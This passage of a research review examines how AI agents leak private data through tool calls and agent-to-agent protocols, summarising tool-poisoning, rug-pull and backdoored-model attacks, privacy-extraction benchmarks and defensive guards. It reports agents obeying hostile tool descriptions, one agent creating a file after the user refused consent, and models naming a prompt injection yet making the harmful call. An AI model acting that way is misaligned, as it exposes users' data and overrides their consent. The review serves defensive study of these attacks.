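A successful demonstration proves that a leak is possible with a particular model, host and set of permissions. It does not measure the share of users affected or the share of attempts that would succeed. Of the teams above, only PromptArmor reported how many trials it ran. All five succeeded, but that is a small sample. An attack that worked 55% of the time would still succeed in all five trials about 5% of the time.

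Researchers also publish the version of an attack that worked. Paul tried several cover stories that Claude treated as suspicious before one succeeded, and Pearcy wrote that perseverance was key. A real attacker can be equally persistent, so the result is informative about a determined attack, but it is a poor guide to how a model responds to hostile text in general. Models also change, and Pearcy's results are for a model from early 2025. PromptArmor's test a year later shows that a much newer model could still fail, though against a different attack.

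Many of these demonstrations come from firms that sell defences. Invariant Labs recommended its own software in its post, and Unit 42's report lists several Palo Alto Networks products. These firms therefore have a reason to choose alarming scenarios and describe them in strong terms, but that does not make their logs false. Microsoft and Anthropic changed their products after reports, which provides a partial check and is better evidence of a real flaw than an attack on a simulation that a security firm built itself.

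Some of the firms' statements also run against their commercial interest. Unit 42 wrote that it had not observed its attack in the wild, and Cato AI Labs, where Simonovich works, knew of no exploitation of ReLeak. This is only weak evidence that no attacks have happened, because in most of these demonstrations the user saw no sign that data had left.

### Approval, and changes after it

A common reply is that the user must first install or approve the hostile component. LevelBlue's consultant argued that MCP tools mostly run on the user's own computer, so an attacker who can modify them is already inside and "you have lost that fight". Cursor responded similarly in 2025 after the security company Zenity Labs showed that a support ticket could make Cursor's agent leak an access token. Cursor called this a known issue and advised users to review each MCP server before installing it, as Willison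 reported.

The reply is partly right. Someone who installs only a few tools from known companies is much less exposed than someone who adds every tool that looks useful, and none of these demonstrations measured how often people install hostile ones. But the reply doesn't apply to ReLeak, which required only that an email arrive. It also applies poorly to remote agents, as the LevelBlue consultant acknowledged, because they run on other people's machines and an orchestrator may be able to find new ones by itself.

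Even for installed tools, the user may not know what they are approving. In Invariant Labs' first test, the user approved a call to add two numbers but could not see that it contained the key. A remote server for adding numbers gets the user's files only if the agent sends them, so connecting to it does not put the attacker on the machine in the way LevelBlue assumes.

Refusing a tool call may not help either. In one of Pearcy's tests, the user declined to let the adding tool run. The tool's description contained an instruction for a refusal, and the agent used a tool from a different server to create a file without asking for consent.

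A provider can also change a description after the user has approved it, which Invariant Labs calls a "rug pull". The host may ask for approval only when the user first adds the server, but the server supplies its tool descriptions again on later connections, so the agent could receive text that the user never reviewed. The firm compares this to public libraries of Python code, where attackers have uploaded packages and later added harmful code to them. It did not report testing such a change, but MCP's design makes one possible by explicitly letting servers alter their tool lists.

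Unit 42 applies the same reasoning to A2A, where a trusted agent can turn malicious by updating its card or the program behind it. The provider can also sign the new card.

Invariant Labs recommends that clients store a hash of the approved description and compare it with the current description's hash before each use. A hash is a short code computed from the text that changes if the text does. Trail of Bits recommends alerting the user or an administrator whenever a description changes or a new tool appears. Either measure would detect a rewritten description, but honest providers also revise theirs, so someone has to read each change and decide whether it is harmless. The hash also still matches if a provider leaves the description alone and changes what its server does with the data.

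## Experiments on what agents put into tool calls

The demonstrations showed that private data can leak through a tool call, but few of the teams counted how often their attempts failed. Academic researchers have since run similar tests hundreds or thousands of times on simulated users. The attacks' success rates range from under 1% to over 90%, depending on the model, the attack and what the researchers counted as a success.

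### How often agents overshare

In *ArguShield*, Fu and Fu (2026) measured how often agents overshare when nobody is trying to trick them. They gave four recent models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.7-Code and Qwen3.7-Plus) 120 invented tasks in travel, shopping and healthcare, and labelled each value an agent might send as acceptable, needing the user's confirmation, or out of bounds. The models completed 96% of the tasks, but their rate of unauthorised release was 0.81 on everyday tasks and 0.77 on tasks with stricter limits. This rate includes values that only needed confirmation, so the user would not have refused every release.

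Adding a privacy instruction to the prompt cut the rate to 0.08 or less for every model. However, average task completion fell from about 97% to 75% on the everyday tasks and 69% on the stricter ones, because the models also withheld data that the tools needed.

*ToolMinimize* (2026) reports unnecessary personal data in nearly every tool call. The average call contained 5.9 personal items, about 3.7 of them unnecessary. Results differed little across the four model profiles tested. Medical details appeared in travel, workplace and financial requests, like the hospital appointment in the Lisbon booking.

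These tests give the model both private data and fields that could hold it, so the rates don't describe average use. But such fields are common. Fu and Fu cite a survey of 2,344 tool specifications for OpenAI's GPTs, in which 36.9% had at least one loosely defined text field. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) uses tasks with several tools and checks whether nine agents send each private field only to the tools that need it.

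### How ContextLeak measured a deliberate attack

Jia and colleagues tested whether an agent selects a malicious tool and whether it puts private context into the tool's arguments, which are the first two of their three conditions for a leak. They assumed the third condition holds because Hu and colleagues had already built tools whose code passes on what it receives, and had found that existing code scanners detect such tools unreliably.

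The main test used 200 simulated users, 20 in each of ten areas such as email, finance, medicine and travel. Each user had a request, a short conversation history, a few legitimate tools and one malicious tool. The team tested three kinds of context separately: the user's current request, the conversation history and the list of installed tools.

The selection rate is the share of users for whom the agent chose the malicious tool. For requests and conversations, the team then compared the tool's arguments with the original text:

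similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one text into the other ÷ length of the longer text)

Both quantities are counts of tokens, which are words or parts of words. An exact copy scores 1. The team also used a more lenient score that compares the meanings of the two texts. On conversation history, one weak attack scored 0.07 for edit similarity but 0.38 for meaning. For tool lists, the closest equivalent is recall, the share of the user's tools whose names appeared in the arguments.

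Jia and colleagues calculated similarity and recall only for users whose agent selected the malicious tool. Estimating leakage across all users therefore requires multiplying these scores by the selection rate. For GPT-5.1 and conversation history, the result is 0.67 × 0.91, or about 0.61.

| Model | History: selection rate | History: similarity if selected | History: overall | Current request: overall | Tool list: overall |
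|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

The overall figures are averages in which a user whose agent ignored the malicious tool counts as zero. GPT-5.1 scored 0.61 because the agent selected the tool for 67% of users and then, on average, copied out most of the conversation. The score is not the share of users whose conversations leaked. Qwen-3-8B's results are high partly because the team developed the malicious descriptions against that model.

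An agent can also select a malicious tool without passing it much data. The team adapted two earlier attacks originally meant only to make a tool more attractive. In the conversation tests, the agent selected those tools for 27% and 22% of users, but the similarity scores were only 0.07 and 0.18.

The attack also worked on users unlike those the team had used to develop it. With requests from a different dataset and from unfamiliar areas, such as photography and transport, the selection rate for conversation history was 0.74 and the similarity was 0.88, for an overall score of 0.65.

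### The test on Claude Code

Jia and colleagues also tried the attack on Anthropic's commercial coding agent, Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent selected the malicious tool in 22 of 100 cases. The similarity in those cases was 0.77, or about 0.17 across all 100 if the other 78 count as zero. With only 100 cases, the true selection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 31%.

That is far below GPT-5.1's 0.61, but the set-ups differed. Claude Code had 20 tools to choose from, and the team had developed these descriptions against Qwen-3.5-9B instead of Qwen-3-8B. In the main tests, the attack on tool lists became less effective as the number of honest tools grew. Sonnet 4.6 may be harder to mislead, or the attack may have been less effective because there were more honest tools.

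All of these figures are for users who have already installed the malicious tool. If only one user in a thousand had installed it, the leakage across all users would be about a thousandth as high. The main tests also included few tools that competed with the malicious one, and someone with dozens of tools might be less exposed.

The team did not test credentials. A model might be less likely to leak an access key than a chat about holiday plans, or it might leak both equally often. The attack usually made the malicious tool the agent's first and only call, so the context did not yet contain results from legitimate tools, such as emails or calendar entries, which may be more sensitive than anything the user typed.

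### ContextLeak's defence tests

Jia and colleagues tested four detectors on 200 of their malicious descriptions and 200 honest ones. Three look for prompt injection in general, and the fourth, Ant Group's MCPScan, is specific to MCP tools. All four missed between 97% and 100% of the malicious descriptions and wrongly flagged at most 2% of the honest ones. The team says the detectors missed the malicious descriptions because they read like plausible documentation and contain no explicit command.

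MCPScan normally checks both a tool's code and its description, but the test tools had harmless code, so only the description check could have caught them. A real malicious tool running on the user's machine would need code to pass the data on, which the scanner might also detect. It normally couldn't examine a remote server's code.

The team also tested three versions of Llama-3-8B that other researchers had retrained to resist instructions in untrusted text.

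| Version | Selected the malicious tool (history test) | Selected the right tool (no attack) | Quality of arguments, out of 10 (no attack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67% | 18% | 3.55 |
| StruQ | 6% | 15% | 2.83 |
| SecAlign | 6% | 17% | 2.57 |
| Meta-SecAlign | 68% | 17% | 3.30 |

StruQ and SecAlign greatly reduced the attack's success, while Meta-SecAlign made almost no difference. Jia and colleagues conclude that the first two worked mainly because retraining had made the models worse at using tools. The table only partly supports this. The quality of the models' tool-call arguments did fall, but their accuracy in selecting the right tool dropped by only one to three percentage points, which cannot by itself explain the fall in the attack's success from 67% to 6%.

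The bigger problem is that the original Llama-3-8B selected the right tool only 18% of the time, compared with 58% for Qwen-3.5-9B, so few people would use it as an agent. The test is therefore weak evidence of whether such retraining would protect a capable agent, or how much less useful it would make one.

### Tool-poisoning benchmarks

Other researchers have tested tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains hostile instructions, as in Invariant Labs' demonstrations. *MCPTox*, by Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), was the first large benchmark for these attacks. They wrote 1,348 test cases around 45 real MCP servers and tried them on 20 model configurations. The poisoned tool itself never ran, and an attack counted as successful if the model tried to use a legitimate tool for the harmful action.

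The average success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Even the model that refused most often explicitly refused less than 3% of the time. The most effective attacks, with an average success rate of 46.7%, changed an argument in a call that the user had asked for, such as the recipient of an email. Such a change can make a trusted tool send data to the wrong destination. But the benchmark also covers harms other than leaks, and the researchers recorded the calls that models proposed, not whether any data arrived.

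Wang and colleagues also took hostile text that an older benchmark had placed in tool results and put it in tool descriptions instead. On one model, this text succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for text they had written for descriptions. Tests of hostile emails and web pages may therefore be a poor guide to how a model handles hostile tool descriptions.

*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used real tools in 2,000 attack cases of 12 types, and the highest attack success rate was 75.83%. In one type, a tool requests a value that it doesn't need. The paper's example is the name of the model behind the agent, which is much less sensitive than a conversation, so an agent that supplies it might still withhold a password.

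The most recent benchmark also tests whether a secret reaches the attacker. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) planted a secret in a folder the agent could read, connected the agent to a legitimate server and a malicious one, and gave it a harmless task. A separate server recorded whatever reached the attacker's address. In July 2026, they ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models through 11 frameworks (software libraries for building agents) and one direct connection to the model.

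Attacks were counted as successful in 22.9% of the 9,215 runs with a clear outcome. The secret verifiably reached the recording server in 255 runs, or 2.8% of the total. In another 487 successful runs, the agent contacted the attacker's address without sending the secret. Most of the remaining successes were calls to the malicious server's own tools, which logged the call but sent nothing on. In a real attack, such a call would already have delivered its arguments to the attacker. A real attacker would therefore have obtained the secret in between 2.8% and 22.9% of runs.

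The choice of framework usually made little difference. Nine of the 12 set-ups had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and none of the 12 deliberately checked descriptions for hostile text. The Pydantic AI framework had a lower rate of 16.6% because it rejects tools with duplicate names, which happened to block 14 scenarios.

Shaikh and Montaruli filed five reports about these weaknesses with four organisations, which rejected them all. The maintainers of LangChain, a widely used framework, replied that the library is supposed to pass on a server's information unchanged. The maintainers of MCP's software kit said that the host should review tool calls. Microsoft and the company behind the Haystack framework treated servers as already trusted by the user.

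The two researchers also built a simple scanner that looks for commands, encoded text and unusual length. It caught 20 of their 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 7.2% of honest descriptions. The detectors in ContextLeak's tests caught at most 3%, which suggests that open commands are much easier to detect than a plausible reason for sharing data.

### Do abler models leak more?

ContextLeak, MCPTox and MCP Security Bench all suggest that more capable models are more vulnerable, because they are better at following instructions and using tools. Some results support this. When the original Llama-3-8B selected ContextLeak's malicious tool, it reproduced the conversation with a similarity of only 0.30, far below the stronger models. In MCPTox, turning on reasoning, which lets a model work through a problem before it answers, raised the attack success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points for each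 of four Qwen3 models.

Model size had a less regular effect in the same tests. With reasoning on, attacks succeeded 41.8% of the time against the Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters (here, the adjustable numbers inside a model), 27.1% against the one with 14 billion, 58.5% against the one with 32 billion and 50.6% against the one with 235 billion. The three most vulnerable models in MCPTox included a very large one, DeepSeek-R1, and a fairly small one, Phi-4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was slightly below average at 34.3%.

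ContextLeak's results are also mixed. GPT-5.1 leaked more of the tool list than any other model, but the small Gemma model leaked more of the conversation history than GPT-5.1 did. GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5.1 on conversation history and leaked more of the current request. The comparison favours Jia and colleagues' suggestion because Qwen-3.5-9B, which they cite as a newer and more vulnerable model, belongs to the same family as the model they used to develop the attack.

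Shaikh and Montaruli's results on newer models contradict a general rule that ability increases exposure.

| Model | Attack success rate, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

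Anthropic's newer models resisted much better than its older ones, but Mistral Large 3 was about twice as vulnerable as its predecessor. Shaikh and Montaruli infer that a provider's investment in safety training matters more than a model's size or age. This fits their results, but they did not measure that investment.

*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compares GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It measures how often a model called a malicious tool, not how much data it sent. For attacks that relied mainly on a tool's description, the average rate was lower or unchanged in the newer models. For one of these attacks, it fell from 35% to 17%. Attacks that exploited the protocol itself still worked at least 94% of the time on average. But Opus 4.6 was more vulnerable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet to one description-based attack, at 50% compared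 with 30%.

A low attack success rate can also have other causes. Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70.9% of the time in MCPTox but 3.6% of the time in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests. The attacks and measures differed, and the later study did not check how well each model completed its tasks without an attack, so a model that rarely uses tools properly would look safe.

Shaikh and Montaruli also based their scenarios on published attacks, and newer models may have been trained on similar ones. A determined attacker would instead adapt the text to the model, as Jia and colleagues did. Recognising an attack does not always stop it either, since in four of the ten runs in which Claude Sonnet 5 failed, the model described the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call.

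The evidence best supports the view that a model has to be reasonably good at using tools before it can leak much through them, but that beyond that point better models can be more or less vulnerable, depending on their training. It is unclear whether resisting hostile commands makes a model less likely to overshare in general. Fu and Fu found heavy oversharing without any attack, but they did not test the Claude models that best resisted poisoned descriptions.

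### Models with tampered weights

The experiments so far assume that nobody has tampered with the model. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) examined an attack in which someone retrains an open model and publishes it as a specialised assistant. They retrained a model so that, when asked about certain subjects, it retrieved the user's stored details and put them in an outgoing web request.

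The researchers altered three models with between 7 and 20 billion parameters and tested them in an isolated environment with invented user data. In every configuration, the models attempted the leak in more than 94% of relevant queries and at most 1.2% of unrelated ones. Their scores on a standard test of conversation fell by less than 1%, so a user trying such a model would probably notice nothing wrong.

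The attack works only if a user downloads the altered model and gives it access to stored personal details and a tool that can contact outside addresses. A company that uses a hosted model from an established provider or restricts outgoing connections is less exposed.

Zhang and Pei also estimated how much an attacker could learn over a longer conversation, in which the attacker's server sends back text that prompts the model to draw out more details. If the user keeps cooperating, they estimated that the attacker would get about 7.8 of ten personal details after five turns. They calculated this upper bound from separate success rates rather than measuring it in conversations with real people. Their estimates are much lower for users who change the subject or stop answering.

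Inspecting tool descriptions would not prevent this attack, because the altered model can start the leak without a misleading description. The two security filters that Zhang and Pei tested did not stop it either, because they examine the text a search returns and not the outgoing request.

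## Experiments on leaks between agents

An agent that delegates a task writes free-form messages to another agent and may have to answer its questions. Researchers have measured how much private data leaks when both agents cooperate honestly, when the other agent asks for more than it needs, and when a participant abuses the protocol.

### Disclosure between cooperating agents

*Privacy in Action* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) builds on PrivacyLens, a set of 493 written scenarios in which an assistant must complete a task without revealing something private. In the original test, the model reads a fixed record of earlier steps and produces only the final action. The team rebuilt 150 scenarios as live tasks, in which OpenAI's o3 model had to find the relevant material itself through MCP tools for Gmail and the note-taking app Notion. In another version, a second agent delivered the request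 on the other person's behalf through a partial reimplementation of A2A.

The agent leaked private information in 17.4% of cases in the written test, 26.3% with live MCP tools and 24.3% with A2A added, although nobody attacked it in any version. The two live rates differ by only about three cases in 150. In both live versions the agent also sent its answer as an ordinary email, so the test provides little evidence of what it would write in an A2A message.

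Wang and colleagues attribute the higher leak rates in live runs to noise. In the written scenarios, the earlier searches had all gone smoothly, but live searches sometimes failed or returned the same material twice. In one case, an agent had to answer a proposal from someone at another company. It could use a public presentation on industry trends but not a confidential strategy plan. The live searches found the plan but not the presentation, and the agent leaked the plan in its reply. A simpler search tool led to more careful replies, though the team gave no leak rate for it.

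In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) studied longer exchanges. They gave each agent the profile of an invented person, with 147 personal facts on average, and had pairs of agents hold everyday conversations, such as a tenant negotiating with a landlord. Ten profiles and 49 tasks produced 4,410 combinations. Over six turns, Llama 3.1 8B disclosed about 1% of the facts it should have withheld, and Qwen3 4B Thinking about 4%. Because these are shares of facts rather than of conversations, a 4% rate would mean that if 100 facts in a profile were unsuitable for a landlord, four of them came out in a typical conversation.

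The researchers conclude that more capable models leak more, but the pattern may have more to do with how much a model says than with its ability. They measured ability as the share of necessary facts that the model passed on, which was 26% for the Llama model and 41% for the Qwen model. A model that says little will therefore score low on both ability and leakage. The much larger Qwen3 30B model shared fewer necessary facts than the 4B model and also leaked less.

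Longer conversations had a less consistent effect than the paper's summary suggests. The leak rate for Qwen3 4B Thinking rose from 1.6% after one turn to 4.9% after six, but the other two models tested at both lengths showed little or no increase. Most leaks came in the first two turns. Changing the receiving model made almost no difference, so leakage depended mainly on the agent that held the data.

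An instruction to share only what suited the context lowered the Qwen 4B model's leakage rate by about two percentage points but barely affected several other models. A prompt that stressed completing the task raised leakage by 39% on average, even though it also told the agents not to share private information.

### Making the model check each disclosure

A model can recognise that a fact is private and still send it. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the written PrivacyLens scenarios, it classified private information correctly 98% of the time but leaked it in 33% of cases, despite instructions to be discreet. In the leaks they examined, the model's written reasoning was about finishing the task and rarely mentioned privacy.

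Their mitigation, PrivacyChecker, makes the model consider privacy before it acts. It draws on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a disclosure is proper if it fits the norms of the setting where the information was first shared. The model lists each piece of information that the task would pass on, along with its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, its type and the conditions for sharing it. It then decides whether each disclosure is appropriate, gives a brief reason, and leaves out or generalises whatever it rejects.

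In the written test, the check reduced GPT-4o's leak rate from 33.1% to 8.3% and DeepSeek-R1's from 36.1% to 7.3%. GPT-4o's average helpfulness, on a scale from 0 to 3, fell from 2.69 to 2.45. That decline is small compared with the drop in task completion that a privacy instruction caused in Fu and Fu's tests, although the tasks were different. In the live test with A2A, o3's leak rate fell from 24.3% to between 6.7% and 8.7%, depending on whether the check was in the agent's instructions, in the email tool's description or in a separate tool.

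The check worked less well on harder tasks. In 36 new cases that required three tools instead of two, it reduced the live leak rate only from 28.6% to 16.7%. In 18 of the 36 leaks that remained when DeepSeek-R1 used the check on the written scenarios, the model had wrongly judged the disclosure acceptable. In another 11, it had correctly judged the disclosure unacceptable but sent the information anyway, which is a reason to enforce the decision outside the model. None of these tests included a partner trying to defeat the check.

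### Whether the recipient is a person or a program

Much of a model's privacy training comes from conversations with people, so it might leak more private data when it writes to another program. *AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark that tracks private data through seven channels in multi-agent systems, gave early evidence of this. It found leaks in 68.8% of messages between agents and 27.2% of output meant for people. But these channels also differ in format and purpose, so the gap might have nothing to do with whether the model is writing to a person or a program.

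In *The Interlocutor Effect*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) isolated the recipient's effect on leaks by changing only the sentence that described the recipient. Four models received the same records, data policy and requests. In plain text, they leaked private data in 83.3% of responses to a person and 94.8% of responses to an AI agent. Both rates are high because the requests asked for private data, some of them deceptively. A check with harmless requests produced leaks in 12% of cases.

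The effect almost vanished when the models had to answer in JSON, a structured data format, with rates of 82.6% for a person and 83.1% for an agent. Since A2A allows both formats, the choice between them might matter. In a follow-up with vaguer requests, GPT-4o leaked an average of 4.2 fields to an ordinary person, 4.8 to a human engineer and 5.0 to an agent. The difference between the engineer and the agent could be due to chance, so a technical setting may make a model leak more whether the recipient is a person or an agent. The follow-up did not confirm the effect on Llama 3.3 70B.

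### Partners that ask for more than they need

Unit 42's demonstration showed a remote agent extracting a conversation through harmless-looking questions. *ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) measures how often such questions work. Its benchmark has 12 fictional users who want help with travel, buying a home or insurance. Each user's assistant can search the user's emails, calendar, medical history and bank records. The assistant plans with an outside agent that offers real options from a catalogue but also asks for a specific private detail, giving a plausible reason. The benchmark contains 611 of these privacy attacks. An attack succeeds if the detail appears in the assistant's messages to the outside agent.

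The travel tasks covered the most models.

| Model | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Required parts of the plan completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.5% | 96.6% |
| Grok 3 | 68.0% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.8% | 95.2% |
| o3-mini | 53.4% | 75.5% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 32.5% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6% | 83.1% |

Gomaa and colleagues argue that more capable models leak more. The extremes of the table fit this claim, but Grok 3 completed more of the plan than GPT-5 and leaked far less often. Similarly, o3-mini completed less than Gemini 2.5 Flash but leaked about twice as often. A model can evidently produce a useful plan without disclosing as much as GPT-5 did.

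The researchers divided the data by its relevance to the task. Some was unrelated, such as a relative's employer, and some was related but private, such as the dates of past trips. The rest was useful to the outside agent, but only in a general form. For example, a home buyer's agent might need to know that the buyer wants a guest room, but not who visits and how often. In the insurance and property tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 leaked the exact details of useful data in 91% to 94% of attacks, related private data in 78% to 83%, and unrelated data in 58% to 72%. Its leak rate for health data was 96% in insurance tasks and 50% in property tasks, although the second figure is based on few cases.

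The model was therefore somewhat sensitive to relevance, and a dishonest partner can exploit this by making a request sound relevant. In the Lisbon booking, the travel company's agent might say that it needs the reason for the trip to find a suitable room. In the conversations the researchers read closely, the assistants never questioned such a claim and had no independent source to check it against.

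Claude Sonnet 4 was much more vulnerable to privacy attacks than to attempts to make it take unwanted actions, such as cancelling a policy. Across all three areas, 73% of the privacy attacks succeeded, compared with 11% of the others. Answering a partner's question looks like part of the agent's task, whereas an unwanted cancellation conflicts with what the user asked for.

Real attackers could be more persistent than the simulated ones. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), who also use the benchmark in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, explain that the outside agent is told to drop an attempt after a few turns if the assistant resists.

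### Attacks on A2A's demonstration systems

Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *A2ASecBench*, tested the system around the A2A protocol as well as the model. They took the A2A project's official sample system, in which a host agent passes a user's requests to three remote agents, and adapted it to travel, healthcare and finance. All the agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The benchmark covers six classes of attack, two of which the researchers list as threats to confidentiality.

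In request forgery, a malicious user sends a remote agent a task containing a link to a resource inside the agent's own network. The agent opens the link with its own privileges and returns the contents, so the victim is the agent's operator. In script injection, a malicious remote agent returns a document containing active code. If the user's browser runs the code when it displays the document, the code could leak the user's data.

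Request forgery and script injection both succeeded in every trial in all three areas, with 100 trials per area. A request forgery counted as successful if a planted marker came back from the internal resource, whereas a script injection counted as soon as a document containing a marker reached the client. The script injection result therefore shows that nothing in the sample system filtered the document. It does not show that a browser ran the code or that any data left the system. Sample code is written to show developers how a protocol works, so companies may add filters that it lacks.

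The team then put NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a widely used filter for language-model applications, between the user and the system's front end. Request forgery still succeeded in 23% to 48% of trials and script injection in 91% to 94%. Li and colleagues suggest that the filter blocked forgery more often because links to internal addresses follow an obvious pattern.

A third class, card spoofing, determines which agent receives the user's data, although the researchers list it as a threat to integrity. Five models each had to pick the genuine agent card from a set with about ten near-identical fakes. They failed 82% of the time on average, compared with about 91% for random choice. With three fakes, the failure rate was 76%, compared with 75% for random choice. The models could barely tell the cards apart by reading them, which is a reason to check signatures and domains in software.

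### Local successes and later consequences

An attack can succeed at one point in a system and still do no harm, because a later agent may notice the problem. Liu and colleagues built Agent-Canary-MAS to measure both the initial success and the resulting harm. It contains 975 pairs of tasks, divided equally between A2A, the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) and Ant Group's Bot Coordination Service (BCS). The two tasks in a pair have the same goal, agents, tools and starting data, but in one a legitimate participant changes something under its control, such as its advertised role. The team ran every pair with each of MiniMax-M3, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra.

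The results use two measures:

local success rate = completed pairs in which the attack achieved its immediate aim ÷ all completed pairs

consequence rate = locally successful attacks that changed the outcome of the task ÷ all locally successful attacks

In the payment example, the attack succeeds locally if the coordinator asks the wrong service for approval. It has a consequence if the payment operator then marks the batch as ready. Multiplying the local success rate by the consequence rate gives roughly the share of completed pairs in which both happened.

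The local success rate was often 90% or higher, but the consequence rate ranged from 7.1% to 100%. The gap between the two rates was large for GLM-5.2.

| Attack class | Protocol | Local success | Consequence rate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returned content gains undue authority | ANP | 97.3% | 7.1% | About 7% |
| Message or task takes an unauthorised route | ANP | 66.7% | 100% | About 67% |
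| Wrong participant takes a role | A2A | 100% | 87.5% | About 88% |
| Message or task takes an unauthorised route | A2A | 99.8% | 75.0% | About 75% |

The second attack did harm about ten times as often as the first, although its local success rate was much lower. Later agents stopped many attacks by asking for more evidence, refusing requests without verifiable authority, or writing their own scripts to check a suspicious answer. Misrouted tasks on ANP and BCS rarely faced such checks. Average consequence rates also differed by model, at 76% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 88% for GLM-5.2.

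These figures mix disclosures with other harms, such as wrong approvals and altered bookings. Disclosures can occur in two of the five attack classes. In the identity class, an unauthorised participant joins the task and receives a request or protected input. In the routing class, a message may reach someone outside its permitted audience, but this class also includes tasks sent to the wrong service and unauthorised changes to the workflow. The team tracked disclosures with synthetic markers but published no separate rate for them.

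A low consequence rate is also less reassuring for private data than for payments, because a later agent can hold a doubtful payment but cannot retrieve a medical detail that has already reached the wrong company. A disclosure that succeeds locally may therefore be harmful even if nothing further happens.

### A guard at the hand-offs

Liu and colleagues also tested a guard that checks messages and other shared objects when agents discover one another, route tasks, use results or reuse old ones. It first compares the available evidence of identity, abilities and permitted routes. If this is inconclusive, the guard uses a model to assess whether the object has the authority that the task requires. The guard can allow the use, restrict it, require fresh verification, or reject the object and look for another verified source. Restrictions stay with the object at later hand-offs, so agents may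 still be able to use a result as information but not to authorise a payment.

On the finance tasks with MiniMax-M3, the guard cut average local success from 86.1% to 53.8% and the average consequence rate from 65.5% to 31.2%. Completion fell from about 99.8% to 95.1%, and was lowest, at 76.7%, for attacks on advertised abilities in BCS. A pair of runs counted as completed if both produced a final result that the team could assess, even a wrong one, so the completion figures may understate the guard's downsides for users.

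The routing results matter most for disclosure. The guard reduced local success in the routing class from 66.7% to zero on BCS, where a central service handles all routing and can block a bad route. On ANP it halved local success, from 66.7% to 33.3%, but every remaining success had a consequence. On A2A, local success fell only from 90.7% to 70.7%. Each rate comes from only 15 task pairs, and the team did not test the guard with the other two models.

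### Simulated partners and model judges

The leak rates in these experiments range from about 1% to 100%, partly because they count different things.

| Study | Does someone attack? | What the rate counts | How the researchers detected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | No | Cases with a private item in the final action | A model |
| Sharma and colleagues | No | Private facts disclosed, out of all that the agent should have withheld | Two models |
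| El Yagoubi and colleagues | Yes, by requesting private data | Responses with any private item | Planted markers, text patterns and a model |
| Gomaa and colleagues | Yes, with plausible reasons | Attacks that obtained the targeted detail | A model |
| Li and colleagues | Yes | For the two confidentiality classes, trials in which a marker came back | Planted markers |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | Immediate successes, then harmful outcomes | Protocol and task records, and a model |

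All the personal data was invented, which protects real people but may inflate the leak rates. Models wrote the profiles in *ConVerse* and *Loose Lips*, and the researchers wanted each profile to contain plenty of secrets. A real user's assistant might have less to reveal, or might hold it in a form that is harder to find. The partner agents were also simulated, so the experiments do not show how often a real company's agent asks for too much.

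Model judges add another source of error. Wang and colleagues read the 36 leaks that remained with DeepSeek-R1 and attributed four to other causes, including an unreliable judge. GPT-5 judged the privacy attacks in *ConVerse* and was also one of the models tested. Gomaa and colleagues compared several models' judgements of how well hotels and other options suited the users, but not their judgements of whether data had leaked. In Agent-Canary-MAS, the judge was the same model as the agents, so both could make the same mistake. Searching for a planted marker avoids these problems but misses paraphrases, such as a message that mentions "a medical visit" without naming the hospital.

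Most of the disclosure rates also come from older models. *Loose Lips* appeared in October 2026 but tested the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families, and *The Interlocutor Effect* used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Liu and colleagues tested much newer models but did not report disclosures separately. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 resisted poisoned tool descriptions far better than its predecessor, so GPT-5's 85% across all the *ConVerse* tasks may be a poor guide to how its successors would perform. But better resistance to poisoned descriptions may not mean fewer disclosures, because a model can learn to recognise the hostile instructions in a poisoned description, while a partner's question about the purpose of a trip may be legitimate.

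## Surveys of published skills and reports from the field

The experiments used invented users, and researchers wrote much of the hostile text. Surveys examine skill packages that people have put online for agents to install, and security companies have reported leaks on real machines.

### Two surveys of skill packages

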